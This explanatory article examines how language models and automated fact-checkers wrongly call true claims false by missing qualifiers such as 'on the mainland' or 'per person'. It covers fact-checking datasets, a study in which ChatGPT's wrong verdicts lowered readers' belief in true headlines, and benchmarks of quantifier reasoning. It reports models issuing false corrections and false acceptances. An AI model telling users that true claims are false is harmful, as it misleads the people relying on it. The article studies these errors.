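# When language models dispute true claims by missing their qualifiers

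## What it means to correct a true claim by missing its qualifier

Most factual statements contain qualifiers, words or phrases such as "in most cases", "in Europe", "per person", "since 2020" or "probably" that limit what the speaker is claiming. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can miss a qualifier and respond to a broader claim than the one the person made. It may then tell the person that a true statement is false.

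Suppose someone writes that Mount Kosciuszko is the highest mountain on the Australian mainland, and a model replies that this is incorrect because Mawson Peak, on Heard Island, is higher. Geoscience Australia's *Australia’s largest, longest and highest features*, updated in November 2026, lists Kosciuszko as the highest mountain on the mainland at 2,228 metres and gives Mawson Peak's height as 2,745 metres. The model is right that Mawson Peak is higher, but the user's claim was about the mainland and is also correct.

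The mistake has three steps. The model overlooks "on the mainland" and takes the claim to be about Australia as a whole. It finds a real counterexample to that broader claim. It then says the person is wrong, although a counterexample to a broad claim doesn't necessarily refute a narrower one. Mentioning Heard Island would have been useful if the model had first agreed with the claim. National Geographic's encyclopedic entry does this, giving Kosciuszko as the tallest peak in mainland Australia and then mentioning the taller one on the island.

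The correction that Mawson Peak is Australia's highest mountain also needs a qualifier. Geoscience Australia places the highest point on Australian territory in the Australian Antarctic Territory, where Mount McClintock rises to 3,490 metres. Parts of the ice there are above 4,000 metres, so an ice dome would be higher still if it counted as a mountain.

The missed qualifier can be a rate, such as "per person", rather than a place. A model might dispute the claim that Iceland generates more electricity per person than any other country by replying that China generates far more. The Government of Iceland's *Energy* page lists Iceland as the world's largest electricity producer per capita, at about 55,000 kilowatt-hours per person a year, against an EU average below 6,000. China does generate far more in total. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source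 of new energy*, report that it generates more electricity than the United States, the EU and India combined. Its output grew by almost 500 terawatt-hours in 2025 alone, according to IntelliNews' *China added a Germany-sized electricity grid last year* (2026), while Iceland's entire yearly demand is around 20 terawatt-hours, according to Blöchliger's OECD chapter, *Powering the electricity sector in the face of climate change*.

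None of this concerns output per person. The Icelandic government's figures date from about 2015 and 2016. The data site LowCarbonPower puts consumption in 2026 at about 46,100 kilowatt-hours per person, down from a 2015 record of about 56,800. China, with some 1.4 billion people, would have to generate about 65,000 terawatt-hours a year to match even the lower number. That is roughly twice the world total implied by Evans and Nam's figures for global growth (940 terawatt-hours, or 3%). A sound objection to the claim would have to name a country with higher output per person.

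### Kinds of qualifier

In the Iceland example, "per person" sets the denominator, or reference class, which is the population or base used to calculate a rate, share or probability. "On the Australian mainland" sets a comparison class, the set of things against which something counts as highest, first, tall or better. Quantifiers such as "all", "most" and "some" indicate how many things a claim covers, and the restrictor is the part of the sentence that specifies which things they range over. In "all primes greater than 2 are odd", the restrictor is "primes greater than 2". Without "greater than 2", the claim would be false because 2 is an even prime.

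The table gives one example of each main kind. Every claim and reply in it is true, but no reply refutes the claim beside it.

| What the qualifier sets | Claim | Reply that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Most mammals bear live young | The platypus lays eggs |
| Comparison class | Mercury is the smallest planet in the solar system | Pluto is smaller |
| Denominator | Iceland generates the most electricity per person | China generates more |
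| Time | In 1980 the Soviet Union was the largest country by area | Russia is the largest country |
| Place | The Goulburn is the longest river in Victoria | The Murray is longer |
| Condition | Water boils at 100 °C at sea-level pressure | It boils at a lower temperature on a mountain |
| Certainty | A fair die will probably not land on six | It can land on six |

The kinds overlap. "On the Australian mainland" names a place and so also limits which mountains are being compared. The river example is the trickiest of the seven, because the Murray runs along much of Victoria's northern border and looks like a Victorian river on a map. Geoscience Australia explains that the border follows the southern bank, so only about 11 kilometres of the Murray count as Victorian, compared with 654 kilometres for the Goulburn.

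This mistake is especially likely with superlatives and universal claims. *SciLens* (2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims that strictly tests words such as "all", "only" and "highest", because a single counterexample can falsify the claim. The policy is reasonable, but the counterexample has to come from inside the comparison class. If a checker misses "on the mainland" in a claim about Australia's highest mountain, it will wrongly treat Mawson Peak, which is on an island, as a counterexample.

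### Verdicts, evidence and two directions of error

In automated fact-checking, a system receives a claim together with evidence, such as passages, tables or charts that may bear on it, and returns a label called a verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) uses two of the standard datasets. FEVER, a collection of claims derived from Wikipedia, has three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims, adds a fourth for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Journalists' scales can be finer, as with PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on the PolitiFact scale.

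The three FEVER labels closely match those of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have widely treated claim verification as a case of NLI.

When a qualifier is easily dropped, it matters a great deal whether evidence contradicts a claim or leaves it open. A checker might be given the Kosciuszko claim and a single passage saying that Mawson Peak on Heard Island is 2,745 metres high. The passage neither supports nor contradicts the claim, because it contains nothing about the mainland, so the right verdict is "not enough information". A checker that answers "refuted" has missed the qualifier, as the chatbot did. A reliable report of a 2,300-metre mountain in Victoria would justify "refuted".

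Some systems blur this distinction by design. SciLens returns "Refuted" when any central part of a claim is contradicted, missing from the evidence or merely unclear. Liu and colleagues use a closed-world assumption, under which a checker rejects a claim unless the evidence supports every part of it. This is a defensible way to screen scientific claims against a fixed document, but it is a poor guide to conversation, where "you are wrong" and "I can't confirm that" mean quite different things. A count of rejected claims mixes the two.

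*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter rule. One model audits each quotation for what it establishes and whether it covers the claim. The program then returns "refuted" only if an accepted finding contradicts the claim and none supports it. A quotation about Heard Island should fail that audit. However, machines still struggle with verdicts between "supported" and "refuted". In the second public competition on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either the not-enough-evidence class or the conflicting-evidence class.

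A false correction is telling someone that a true claim is wrong. The opposite error, a false acceptance, is judging a false or unsupported claim to be supported. Missing a qualifier can cause either error. For example, the claim that the Murray is the longest river in Victoria is false, but a model that misses "in Victoria" will agree with it, because the Murray is well known as Australia's longest river. A fair test has to count both errors, because a model can avoid all false acceptances by disputing every claim, or all false corrections by agreeing with every claim.

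### What a wrong "false" does to a reader

An experiment on news headlines suggests that wrongly disputing a true claim can matter even though the person who made it can look it up. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 people in the United States the same 40 real political headlines, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favourable to each party. The team preregistered the study, filing its main predictions and analysis plan in advance.

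Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within both groups, some saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's assessment under every headline, some could choose whether to open that assessment, and some saw fact checks written by people. The researchers collected all the ChatGPT assessments on 25 January 2023, asking the chatbot once about each headline whether it was likely to be true. Three of the authors then sorted the answers.

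ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and expressed uncertainty about the other two. It called three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and expressed uncertainty about the other 13.

The preregistered comparison was of discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. Seeing ChatGPT's assessments lowered it by 4.5 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from no effect, while seeing human fact checks raised it by about 18 points. That contrast needs some care because the researchers added the human condition a year later, at reviewers' request, and the two kinds of text differed in more than authorship. Each human fact check opened with a flat verdict and a judgement of the publisher's reliability.

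Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.75 percentage points compared with the group that saw no fact checks (95% confidence interval 6.89 to 18.67). Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Both figures come from an exploratory analysis outside the preregistered predictions, and they are based on very few headlines. The drop is sizeable, though, and a regression analysis in the supplement gives a consistent result.

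Those four errors came from stale or missing knowledge, not dropped qualifiers. The headlines appeared in August and September 2022, and the chatbot's replies referred to knowledge that ended in 2021 or reported finding no credible coverage. One headline, about Donald Trump pledging to pardon some of the January 6 defendants, does contain a qualifier, "some", but the reply's objection did not concern that word. It said that Trump had made no recent public statement about such pardons as of 2021. The experiment therefore measures how a mistaken "false" affects readers when it results from stale or missing knowledge. A false correction like the Kosciuszko one could well persuade more people, because it includes a fact that proves true when checked, but that is conjecture.

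The chatbot was also an old version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn and DeVerna described to PsyPost as "now outdated". Newer experiments support the same conclusion about readers, though not necessarily about models. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), 705 Americans talked with live chatbots about headlines. The fact checks mostly moved belief in the right direction, but people also revised their judgements when a check was incorrect or inconclusive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a bare hint from an AI moved participants from a true claim to a false one as easily as from a false one to a true one. The AI was better at moving them towards the truth only when they had a conversation with it. A one-line "actually, that's incorrect"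 is much closer to the bare hint than to a conversation.

### Evidence from the side

Research has mostly studied this error indirectly. Work on how chatbots treat users' statements has concentrated on the opposite failure, accepting false ones. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes models' reluctance to challenge false statements as well documented, and studies how they muddle the challenges they do make. Liu and colleagues likewise built their test to catch false acceptance, and their findings about rejected true claims are a by-product.

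On a benchmark of claims about scientific charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 92.5% of the ordinary false claims but accepted only 55.9% of the true ones. Some of the true claims may have been rejected because the model missed their qualifiers. Other possible causes are misread charts and a tendency to reject claims whenever the evidence is hard to find, and Liu and colleagues favour the latter explanation. A user's complaint that a chatbot is argumentative doesn't show the cause either. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to give the model the same claim with and without its qualifier and compare the verdicts. For example, the Kosciuszko sentence could be tested with "on the mainland" and then with "in Australia".

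## Deciding which verdict a qualified claim deserves

Comparing a model's verdicts on a claim with and without its qualifier tells a researcher little unless the right verdict is clear in both cases. A judge, human or machine, can work it out in four steps:

1. Find everything that limits the claim: the quantifier and its restrictor, the comparison class, the denominator, the time and place, and the degree of certainty.
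2. Restate the claim with all of these spelled out, including any that the speaker left to context.
3. Ask what would make the restated claim false.
4. Look for that in the evidence. The verdict is "refuted" if it is there, "supported" if the evidence rules it out, and "not enough information" otherwise.

The annotator guidelines in *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) discuss the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. Only another countrywide curfew between independence in 1963 and the pandemic could refute it. "Nationwide" excludes a curfew in a single city, and "since independence" excludes one that the colonial government imposed. In the guidelines' example, the annotator finds no earlier nationwide curfew but can't be sure that a record of one would have reached the internet, so the label is "not enough evidence".

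The third step matters most. Someone who searches for facts that seem to clash with the Kosciuszko claim will find Mawson Peak at once, but it won't come up if they search for a higher mountain on the mainland.

### Which way the error goes

Dropping a qualifier usually makes a phrase broader. "Primes greater than 2" becomes "primes", which also includes 2. Whether this turns a true claim false or a false claim true depends on the quantifier and the phrase's position in the sentence, which together determine a property called monotonicity. A position is upward monotone if putting a broader phrase there always keeps a true sentence true, and downward monotone if putting a narrower one there always does. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of both: if every person bought a movie ticket, then every young person bought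 a ticket. "Person" is in a downward monotone position and is narrowed to "young person", while "movie ticket" is in an upward monotone position and is broadened to "ticket".

Sets make this easier to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* treats a quantifier as a relation between two sets: A, the things the restrictor picks out, and B, the things the predicate is true of. "All A are B" means that A lies entirely inside B. "Some A are B" means that the two sets overlap, and "no A are B" means that they don't. "Most A are B" means that more members of A are inside B than outside it. If all of A lies inside B, so does any part of A, so the restrictor of "all" is downward. If A overlaps B, so does any set that contains A, so the restrictor of "some" is upward.

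The table's second and third columns give the standard classification, on which the encyclopedia and Yanaka and colleagues agree. The last two columns give the error a judge can make by dropping a qualifier from that position.

| Quantifier | Restrictor | Predicate | Qualifier dropped from restrictor | Qualifier dropped from predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Downward | Upward | False correction | False acceptance |
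| Some | Upward | Upward | False acceptance | False acceptance |
| No | Downward | Downward | False correction | False correction |
| Most | Neither | Upward | Either | False acceptance |
| Exactly (a number) | Neither | Neither | Either | Either |

"All primes greater than 2 are odd" is true, because an even number above 2 is divisible by 2 and so can't be prime. A judge who misses "greater than 2" will wrongly correct the claim by pointing out that 2 is an even prime.

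"Some even numbers greater than 2 are prime" is the negation of the first claim, and it is false. Without "greater than 2" it becomes true, again because 2 is an even prime, so a judge that misses the qualifier will wrongly accept it. This judge would look too critical on a test made up only of "all" sentences and gullible on one made up only of "some" sentences, although both errors come from missing the qualifier.

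The table shows which errors are possible, but many dropped qualifiers don't change the verdict. "All primes greater than 2 are positive" is still true without "greater than 2". Dropping the qualifier from an "all" claim changes the verdict only if everything that meets the qualifier fits the predicate and something it excludes doesn't. For a "some" claim, the verdict changes only if nothing that meets the qualifier fits the predicate and something it excludes does.

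Other words in the sentence can reverse the direction. Yanaka and colleagues note that "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner", because "not" turns a downward position into an upward one. "Without", "rarely" and "if" also create downward positions. The systems the team tested handled downward positions worse than upward ones. A judge therefore has to read the whole sentence before deciding whether missing a qualifier makes the claim stronger or weaker.

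Two sorts of qualifier don't fit the table. Words such as "former" and "fake" don't narrow a class (former presidents aren't a kind of current president), so dropping them changes the subject. Words such as "most" and "probably" limit how strong the claim is. Reading "Most mammals bear live young" as a claim about all mammals, or "probably" as "certainly", makes the claim stronger and so easier to refute. In a plain affirmative sentence, that mistake can only produce false corrections.

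### Why "most" follows neither pattern

Missing the word "most" is a different error from missing part of its restrictor, the phrase that specifies which things are counted. Westerståhl points out in *Explaining Quantifier Restriction* that the truth of "Most students came to the party" doesn't depend on how many non-students were there. If a judge ignores the restrictor, non-students are counted too, which can change the verdict in either direction.

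A judge who misses a qualifier can reject a true claim or accept a false one. One true claim about the whole numbers from 2 to 100 is that most of those below 8 are prime, since four of the six are (2, 3, 5 and 7). A judge who drops "below 8" will wrongly reject this claim, because only 25 of the 99 numbers in the whole range are prime. The claim that most of those below 8 are composite, meaning that they have smaller factors other than 1, is false. The same judge will wrongly accept it, because 74 of the 99 numbers are composite.

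The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average:

overall share = w × (share among those kept) + (1 − w) × (share among those excluded)

Here w is the fraction of the whole group that the qualifier kept. In the example, 6/99 × 4/6 + 93/99 × 21/93 comes to 25/99, or about 25%. "Most" requires a share above one half, so one platypus refutes "all mammals bear live young" but not "most mammals bear live young". A large excluded group can pull the average to either side of one half, and nobody can tell which from the sentence without the numbers.

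Dropping a qualifier from a claim with "exactly" can make a true claim false or a false claim true. According to the encyclopedia, "exactly three" combines "at least three" with "at most three", and dropping a qualifier can make the first true or the second false. For example, "Exactly one even number is prime" is true but becomes false without "even", while "Exactly one prime greater than 2 is even" is false but becomes true without "greater than 2". People also use a bare "three" to mean either "exactly three" or "at least three".

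### Superlatives and rates

A superlative combines two claims. "Titan is Saturn's largest moon" means that Titan is a moon of Saturn and that no moon of Saturn is larger. The second is a "no" claim, so dropping its qualifier can make it false. Dropping "Saturn's" repeats the Kosciuszko mistake and makes the claim false, because Jupiter's moon Ganymede is larger than Titan.

The first part allows the opposite mistake, accepting a false claim. "Ganymede is Saturn's largest moon" is false because Ganymede orbits Jupiter, but a judge who drops "Saturn's" will accept it, since Ganymede is the largest moon in the solar system. This mistake can only happen when the thing named is outside the comparison class. The claim that the Murray is Victoria's longest river is similar.

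Lower ranks are less predictable, since "second-largest" means that exactly one thing is larger. Rhea is Saturn's second-largest moon but far from second in the solar system. Titan is the second-largest moon in the solar system but the largest of Saturn's.

Monotonicity doesn't apply to rates, because dropping the denominator replaces one quantity with another. "Iceland generates more electricity per person than China" is true, but removing "per person" makes it false. Removing it from the same claim with the countries swapped turns a false claim into a true one.

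Sometimes a claim loses its denominator before it reaches the judge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues mention an entry that read "Is Florida doing five times better than New Jersey?" The article behind it was about deaths from COVID-19, and the guidelines call for rewriting the claim to specify deaths per million people. Even a careful judge who received the short version might compare total deaths and so assess a claim that nobody had made.

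### Restrictions that nobody states

A teacher finishes marking one class's exams and says, "Everyone passed." Listeners take "everyone" to mean everyone in that class, although the sentence doesn't say so. Philosophers and linguists call this quantifier domain restriction, and they disagree about how it works.

Carmichael (2012), in *Quantification and Conversation*, uses the sentence "Everything is in the car" to compare two views. Restrictionists hold that context limits the sentence to something like the things the speaker ought to have packed, so it is literally true. Generalists hold that the sentence is about absolutely everything and is literally false, but that the speaker still communicates the narrower truth because the listener can see that a remark about the whole universe would be absurd.

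*On Quantifier Domain Restriction* (Stanley and Szabó, 2000) surveys the possible accounts and defends a restrictionist one, in which the sentence contains an unpronounced element. Their best-known argument uses "In every room in John's house, every bottle is in the corner". The bottles that matter change from room to room. A single domain that context fixes for the whole remark can't vary this way, but a domain that depends on an unpronounced variable tied to "every room" can.

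Carmichael defends generalism, partly for its simplicity, since it needs no hidden elements. The rest of the argument concerns intuitions, which most people in the debate had counted in favour of restrictionism. "Everything is in the car" is logically equivalent to a clumsy double negative denying that anything is outside the car. In the same situation the first sounds true and the second false, so the two intuitions can't both be right. Carmichael argues that both sentences are false, but the second is so needlessly wordy that listeners don't find a sensible narrower meaning for it. Restrictionists can reply that the odd wording shifts the context to a wider domain. Carmichael answers that they still have to explain why it would shift in a way that makes the speaker wrong.

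A fact-checker doesn't have to wait for this debate to be settled, because both sides agree about what the teacher communicated. If a model replied that most people never sat the exam, a generalist might grant that "Everyone passed" is literally false, but the model would still have failed to assess what the teacher told people. The verdict should apply to the claim the speaker communicated, including its restriction.

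The direction of error is also the same when the restriction is unstated. "Everyone" works like "all", so ignoring an unstated restriction on it causes false corrections. With "Something is not in the car", a model that ignored the restriction would accept the claim even if the family had packed every bag, because plenty of other things are not in the car.

A judge still can't pick whichever domain makes a claim true. If a suitcase for the trip is still in the hall, "Everything is in the car" is false, even if the driver says that "everything" meant the things in the car. The judge has to settle the domain from context before checking the facts. If the context leaves the domain open, as when "everyone" could mean one class or the whole year group, the model should ask or answer for each reading. Claims in fact-checking datasets often lack this context too. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give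 the example "unemployment is rising", which lacks both a place and a period, and they had annotators restore such details from the original article.

### When the class behind a probability is open

Probabilities raise a similar difficulty, called the reference class problem. A 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to at least three groups, and the share of people who live to 80 may well differ between 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. It is unclear which group should determine this person's chance of reaching 80. Philosophers usually regarded this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as frequency within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main accounts of probability either face a version of it or avoid it only by becoming uninformative.

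Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic, so that we speak of the probability of reaching 80 given membership of some group. When applied to fact-checking, this means the truth of a claim about 50-year-old smokers depends only on 50-year-old smokers, and a different figure for marathon runners doesn't contradict it. Hájek concedes that knowing which group to rely on when making a decision remains a practical problem. "But you run marathons" may be sensible advice to someone worried by the smokers' figure, but it isn't evidence that the figure is wrong.

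### True claims that mislead

Speakers sometimes choose a qualifier in order to mislead. Suppose a mayor announces that burglaries have fallen since 2020, knowing that 2020 was an unusually bad year and that there are still more burglaries than in 2015. The claim is true by the four steps, but a model that answers only "supported" helps the mayor mislead people.

AVeriTeC has a fourth label, for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues reserve for claims that are misleading "but not explicitly refuted". Their example is "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only ever run unopposed. The label covers between 6% and 8% of the claims in each part of the dataset.

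The guidelines separate claims that mislead by omission from false claims, and a single word can decide which label applies. Suppose Alice supports industrial subsidies now but used to oppose them. "Alice is a strong supporter of industrial subsidies" gets the fourth label because it leaves out her recent change of position, while "Alice has *always* been a strong supporter" is refuted. The guidelines also treat the claim that Poland has had no terror attacks as refuted, because the evidence showed none before 2015 but some afterwards. The same claim limited to the years before 2015 would have been true.

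The label groups true but misleading claims with claims on which reliable sources disagree, though the two need different replies. Agreement between annotators on verdicts was 0.619 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but that figure covers all four labels. The paper's automated system also did badly on this class, with an F1 score of 0.15 out of 1 even when it was given the annotators' evidence. F1 combines how many such claims a system finds with how often it is right when it uses the label. The paper's explanation is that the system chose this label whenever it found evidence on both sides, and often classed evidence that merely added context to a supported claim as evidence against it. Treating Mawson Peak as an objection would be the same mistake, although nothing in the analysis shows that lost qualifiers caused the system's errors.

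### Experiments on cherry-picked claims

Xu (2026) tested whether newer models use the fourth label when they should in *Cherry-pick Override*. The test set had 285 AVeriTeC claims, including 150 from the conflicting or cherry-picked class. Each model received the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so a poor search couldn't explain a wrong answer. Xu counted a "cherry-pick override" whenever a model answered "supports" or "refutes" for one of those 150 claims.

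The main prompt strongly steered models towards the right label. In it, Xu listed four situations that call for that label, gave three worked examples and told the models not to default to "refutes" when a claim was mainly misleading. A neutral prompt only named and briefly explained the four labels. The table shows how often each model gave an override.

| Model | Detailed prompt | Neutral prompt |
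|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |

The instructions matter a lot, and so does the choice of labels. When Xu removed the fourth label in a separate run with older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "supports" or "refutes" on 84% of the same 150 claims, though "not enough information" was still an option.

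Xu also tested whether the models could identify the conflict. In a fresh conversation that didn't mention verdicts, each model had to say whether the evidence contained both real support and real opposition, and to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra did this on 29 of the 44 claims where it had given an override, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only about 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. So an inability to find the other side doesn't explain most of these two models' overrides, but the probe doesn't show whether they considered that side when choosing the verdict. The probe failed Xu's validity checks for the other two models.

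Having models list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer overrides but mislabeled 11 more of the 100 one-sided claims as conflicting. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b improved without that increase in mislabeling, and Mistral Small 4 didn't improve. The problem extends beyond conflicting evidence, since the four models also answered "supports" or "refutes" between 9% and 29% of the time on the 35 claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence".

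The published override rates don't measure how often models make false corrections, because they combine "supports" and "refutes" verdicts. Some overrides also look correct. Xu describes a panel of three older models that refuted "Waving the British flag will result in arrest for breach of the peace". The evidence was that the police can't arrest people for waving the flag, though in Northern Ireland they treat some loyalist flag displays as a public-order matter. The claim has no qualifier about Northern Ireland and the general rule does refute it, so the complication belongs in the explanation rather than the verdict.

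"Face masks cause hypoxia" is similar. The panel refuted it with 96% confidence, and Xu treats that as an error because long use of N-95 masks might raise carbon dioxide in patients with lung disease. But hypoxia is a shortage of oxygen, so that evidence hardly supports the claim. The panel does seem to have wrongly rejected a third claim, that chain migration lets a person bring dozens of relatives to the United States, apparently because nobody can sponsor an aunt or a cousin directly. The claim left room for the indirect route, in which one relative sponsors the next. If that was the panel's reasoning, it added the qualifier "directly" rather than dropping one.

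The labels are also unreliable, as Xu reports. Two reviewers sorted 20 of the claims under the same written rules. One decided that the conflict should stand for three claims and the other for two, but they had no claims in common. In a separate reading of the same 20, one person found nine with no definite meaning to check, four of them because they didn't include a time. Xu therefore gives no human-confirmed rate for the error.

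### Whether a misleading claim should be called false

The natural reply to the objection about cherry-picking is that a misleading claim needs added context, not the verdict "false". Xu's prompt likewise described "selective truth" as "a distinct category from outright falsehood". If the mayor's burglary figures are right, a model that calls the claim false is making a false statement that the mayor can disprove.

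This reply has a serious difficulty because it lets context help the teacher but doesn't count it against Alice's supporters. The teacher who said "Everyone passed" got credit for what the words communicated, even on the view that they were literally false. It seems only fair to judge Alice's supporters by what their words communicate too, which is that she wins contested elections.

One way to tell whether an awkward fact refutes a claim is to join the two with "though" and see whether a speaker could sensibly assert both. The philosopher Paul Grice used a similar test to distinguish what a speaker says from what they only suggest. A speaker could sensibly say "Alice has never lost an election, though she has always run unopposed", "Burglaries have fallen since 2020, though there are more than in 2015", or "Kosciuszko is the highest mountain on the mainland, though Mawson Peak is higher".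 In each case the added fact is context. "Everyone passed, though three people in the class failed" is a contradiction, so the added fact refutes the claim.

The test doesn't determine how prominent the context should be. A bare "true" would help the mayor almost as much as the original announcement did, so a good answer mentions the peak in the same sentence as the verdict, for example "The claim is right, but 2020 was an exceptional year." For the Kosciuszko claim, the context is optional because few people would be harmed by not knowing about Heard Island. A fact-checker with fixed labels needs something like AVeriTeC's fourth label to make this distinction, but a chatbot can include the context in its answer.

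The test gives no clear result for loose generalisations. One reader might see "Face masks cause hypoxia, though not in healthy people" as a reasonable refinement, and another might see it as a retreat. The original claim, "Face masks cause hypoxia", has no quantifier, and people use such sentences both for what usually happens and for what can happen. Anyone judging it first needs to find out whether the speaker meant all wearers, most of them or a few patients.

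## Testing whether models understand quantifiers and modifiers

A sentence such as "Face masks cause hypoxia" is a poor reading test because people disagree about what it means. Researchers avoid this problem by writing pairs of sentences in which an explicit quantifier or modifier determines the answer. In natural language inference (NLI), the model has to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis.

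Suppose the premise is "Kosciuszko is the highest mountain on the Australian mainland" and the hypothesis is "Kosciuszko is the highest mountain in Australia". The sentences differ only in the qualifier, so a model that misses it will answer that the hypothesis follows. The correct answer doesn't depend on any facts about Heard Island. The pair is still relevant to false corrections, because if one statement entails another, anything that refutes the second also refutes the first. A model that treats the mainland claim as entailing the broader one will take Mawson Peak, on Heard Island, as refuting both.

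### An early model that dropped words freely

In 2019, Yanaka and colleagues published the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which contains 5,382 such pairs. About three-quarters came from crowd workers, who made part of a sentence more specific, and the rest came from linguistics publications and older test sets. In one item, the premise is "Tom hardly ever listens to music" and the hypothesis is "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll". The hypothesis follows because "hardly ever" creates a downward position, where replacing a phrase with a narrower one keeps the sentence true. If the two sentences swap places, the new hypothesis does not follow.

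BERT, an early language model from Google, was trained on MultiNLI, a standard NLI dataset, and then tested on MED. It got 82.7% of the upward items right but only 22.8% of the downward ones. Random guessing would get about 50%, because MED has only two answers, "entailment" and "non-entailment". BERT was therefore applying some rule that gave the wrong answer on downward items. It may have treated broadening a phrase as valid everywhere.

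The results for items with "and" and "or" suggest a cruder rule, which treats dropping words as safe. These items can separate a model that follows this rule from one that treats broadening as safe, because adding "or danced" to "sang" makes the phrase broader even though it makes the sentence longer. "Every man sang" therefore entails "Every man sang or danced". Adding "and danced" also lengthens the sentence but makes the phrase narrower.

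| Items | Result if broadening is always safe | Result if dropping words is always safe | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And", upward position | Right | Right | 94.3% |
| "And", downward position | Wrong | Wrong | 24.5% |
| "Or", upward position | Right | Wrong | 4.2% |
| "Or", downward position | Wrong | Right | 80.4% |

BERT's scores match the second rule in every row. It seems to have learned that a sentence entails any shortened version of itself, which is the mistake behind the Kosciuszko correction.

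Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in MultiNLI's training set, so BERT had few examples to learn from. They added to the training data HELP, a set of about 36,000 automatically generated monotonicity pairs in which downward items far outnumber upward ones. BERT's accuracy on MED's downward items rose from 22.8% to 70.3%, but its accuracy on upward items fell from 82.7% to 76.0%.

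Despite this improvement, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7% on items where two words each reverse the direction of entailment and so cancel out. For example, "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran", because "every" and "not" both reverse the direction. The extra training had apparently taught BERT a second shortcut, not how to work out the direction. BERT also gave the same answers when the team replaced "few" with "a few", although the two expressions create opposite directions.

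### Quantifiers in ordinary benchmarks

MED concentrates on hard cases, so it can't show how much quantifiers matter in ordinary test sets. In *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022) found quantifiers in about 10% of NLI hypotheses and 5% of the questions in question-answering benchmarks.

Accuracy was slightly lower on items with quantifiers. Across the English NLI sets, BERT scored 84.4% overall and 83.3% on these items, while RoBERTa, a stronger successor, scored 87.3% and 85.5%. BERT scored about ten percentage points lower on "most" and "few" than on most other counting expressions, such as "some" and "all", and RoBERTa scored about five points lower.

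One of the errors looks very much like a dropped quantifier. A passage describes a man's last statements, one in Latin and the rest in German. Asked which language most of the statements were in, RoBERTa answered "Latin and German", which would be a good answer if the question didn't include "most".

Cui and colleagues also built a harder test, GQNLI, with 300 hypotheses. They wrote 100 premise-hypothesis pairs by hand, keeping ones that RoBERTa misclassified or classified with low confidence, and made the rest by swapping ordinary words. In one item, the premise is that six children are standing on a mountain, two-thirds in red tops and one-third in green. The hypothesis that between 80% and 90% of the children are not wearing red contradicts the premise, because the true share is one-third.

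The best model got 48.0% on GQNLI, where guessing among the three labels would give 33%. The team selected the items for difficulty, so this score doesn't estimate how often models misread quantifiers in normal text. The successes were also fragile. One model answered the item about the children correctly but got it wrong when the tops were beige and cyan, although the colours don't affect the arithmetic.

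### The dispute over "few" and "most"

Larger models usually do better on language tests, but in 2022 Michaelov and Bergen reported that they did worse with "few", a pattern known as inverse scaling. Their test used predictions of the next word instead of NLI labels. It had 120 phrases such as "postmen carry", each with a quantifier in front and either a typical ending ("mail") or an atypical one ("oil"). They measured how unexpected each ending was to the model:

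surprisal of a word = −log(probability of the word, given the words before it)

"Mail" should have a lower surprisal than "oil" after "Most postmen carry" and a higher one after "Few postmen carry". Larger models did better on the first comparison and worse on the second.

Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same probabilities and argued that the method was faulty. Removing the quantifier from the sentence barely changed the curves. As models grow, they learn that postmen carry mail, which raises their score for "most" and lowers it for "few" whether or not they have understood either word. The choice of "oil" was also arbitrary, since "fish" would be just as odd.

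Gupta's own comparisons change only what comes before the last word. The table uses "mail" as the example, but Gupta also ran each comparison in reverse on the atypical words.

| Comparison | Expected if the model uses the quantifier | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| "Mail" against "oil", both after "few" (Michaelov and Bergen) | "Oil" is more likely | Worse |
| "Mail" after "most" against "mail" after "few" | More likely after "most" | Better |
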